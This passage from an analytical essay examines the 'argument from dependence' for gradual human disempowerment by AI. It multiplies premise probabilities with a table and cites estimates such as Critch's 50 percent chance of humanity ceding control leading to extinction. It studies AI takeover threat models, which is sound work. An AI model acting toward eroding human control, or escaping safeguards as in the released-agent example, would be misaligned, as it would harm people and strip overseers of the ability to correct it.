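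Jedlička accepts that some paths may still end in disempowerment, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out. He does not estimate how likely any of these paths is. His critique gives good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but a future with more conflict isn't necessarily safer.

### How the premises combine

The argument from dependence holds only if all five of its premises are true, so it can't be more likely to hold than the least likely of them. Suppose each premise has a 70 percent chance of being true if the ones before it are. The chance that all five are true is then 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent.

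| Chance of each premise, given the earlier ones | Chance of all five |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |

These figures are only illustrations, but they show that two people who disagree modestly about each premise can reach very different conclusions. The premises also make one another more likely, so it would be a mistake to estimate each one as if the others were false. For example, an organisation whose staff have lost a skill is less likely to notice that a system is doing the job badly.

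A low figure for this chain would not mean AI is safe overall, because some dangers don't require dependence. Hendrycks and colleagues think a single person could cause a catastrophe by releasing a powerful AI agent without safeguards.

Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch, who believes there is a 50 percent chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. For five premises to yield that figure, each would have to be about 87 percent likely given the earlier ones. Critch is describing a somewhat different process, in which automated industries become able to sustain an economy without people. Sienicki and Sienicki give no probability of extinction, which is easier to defend while there is so little evidence for the later steps.
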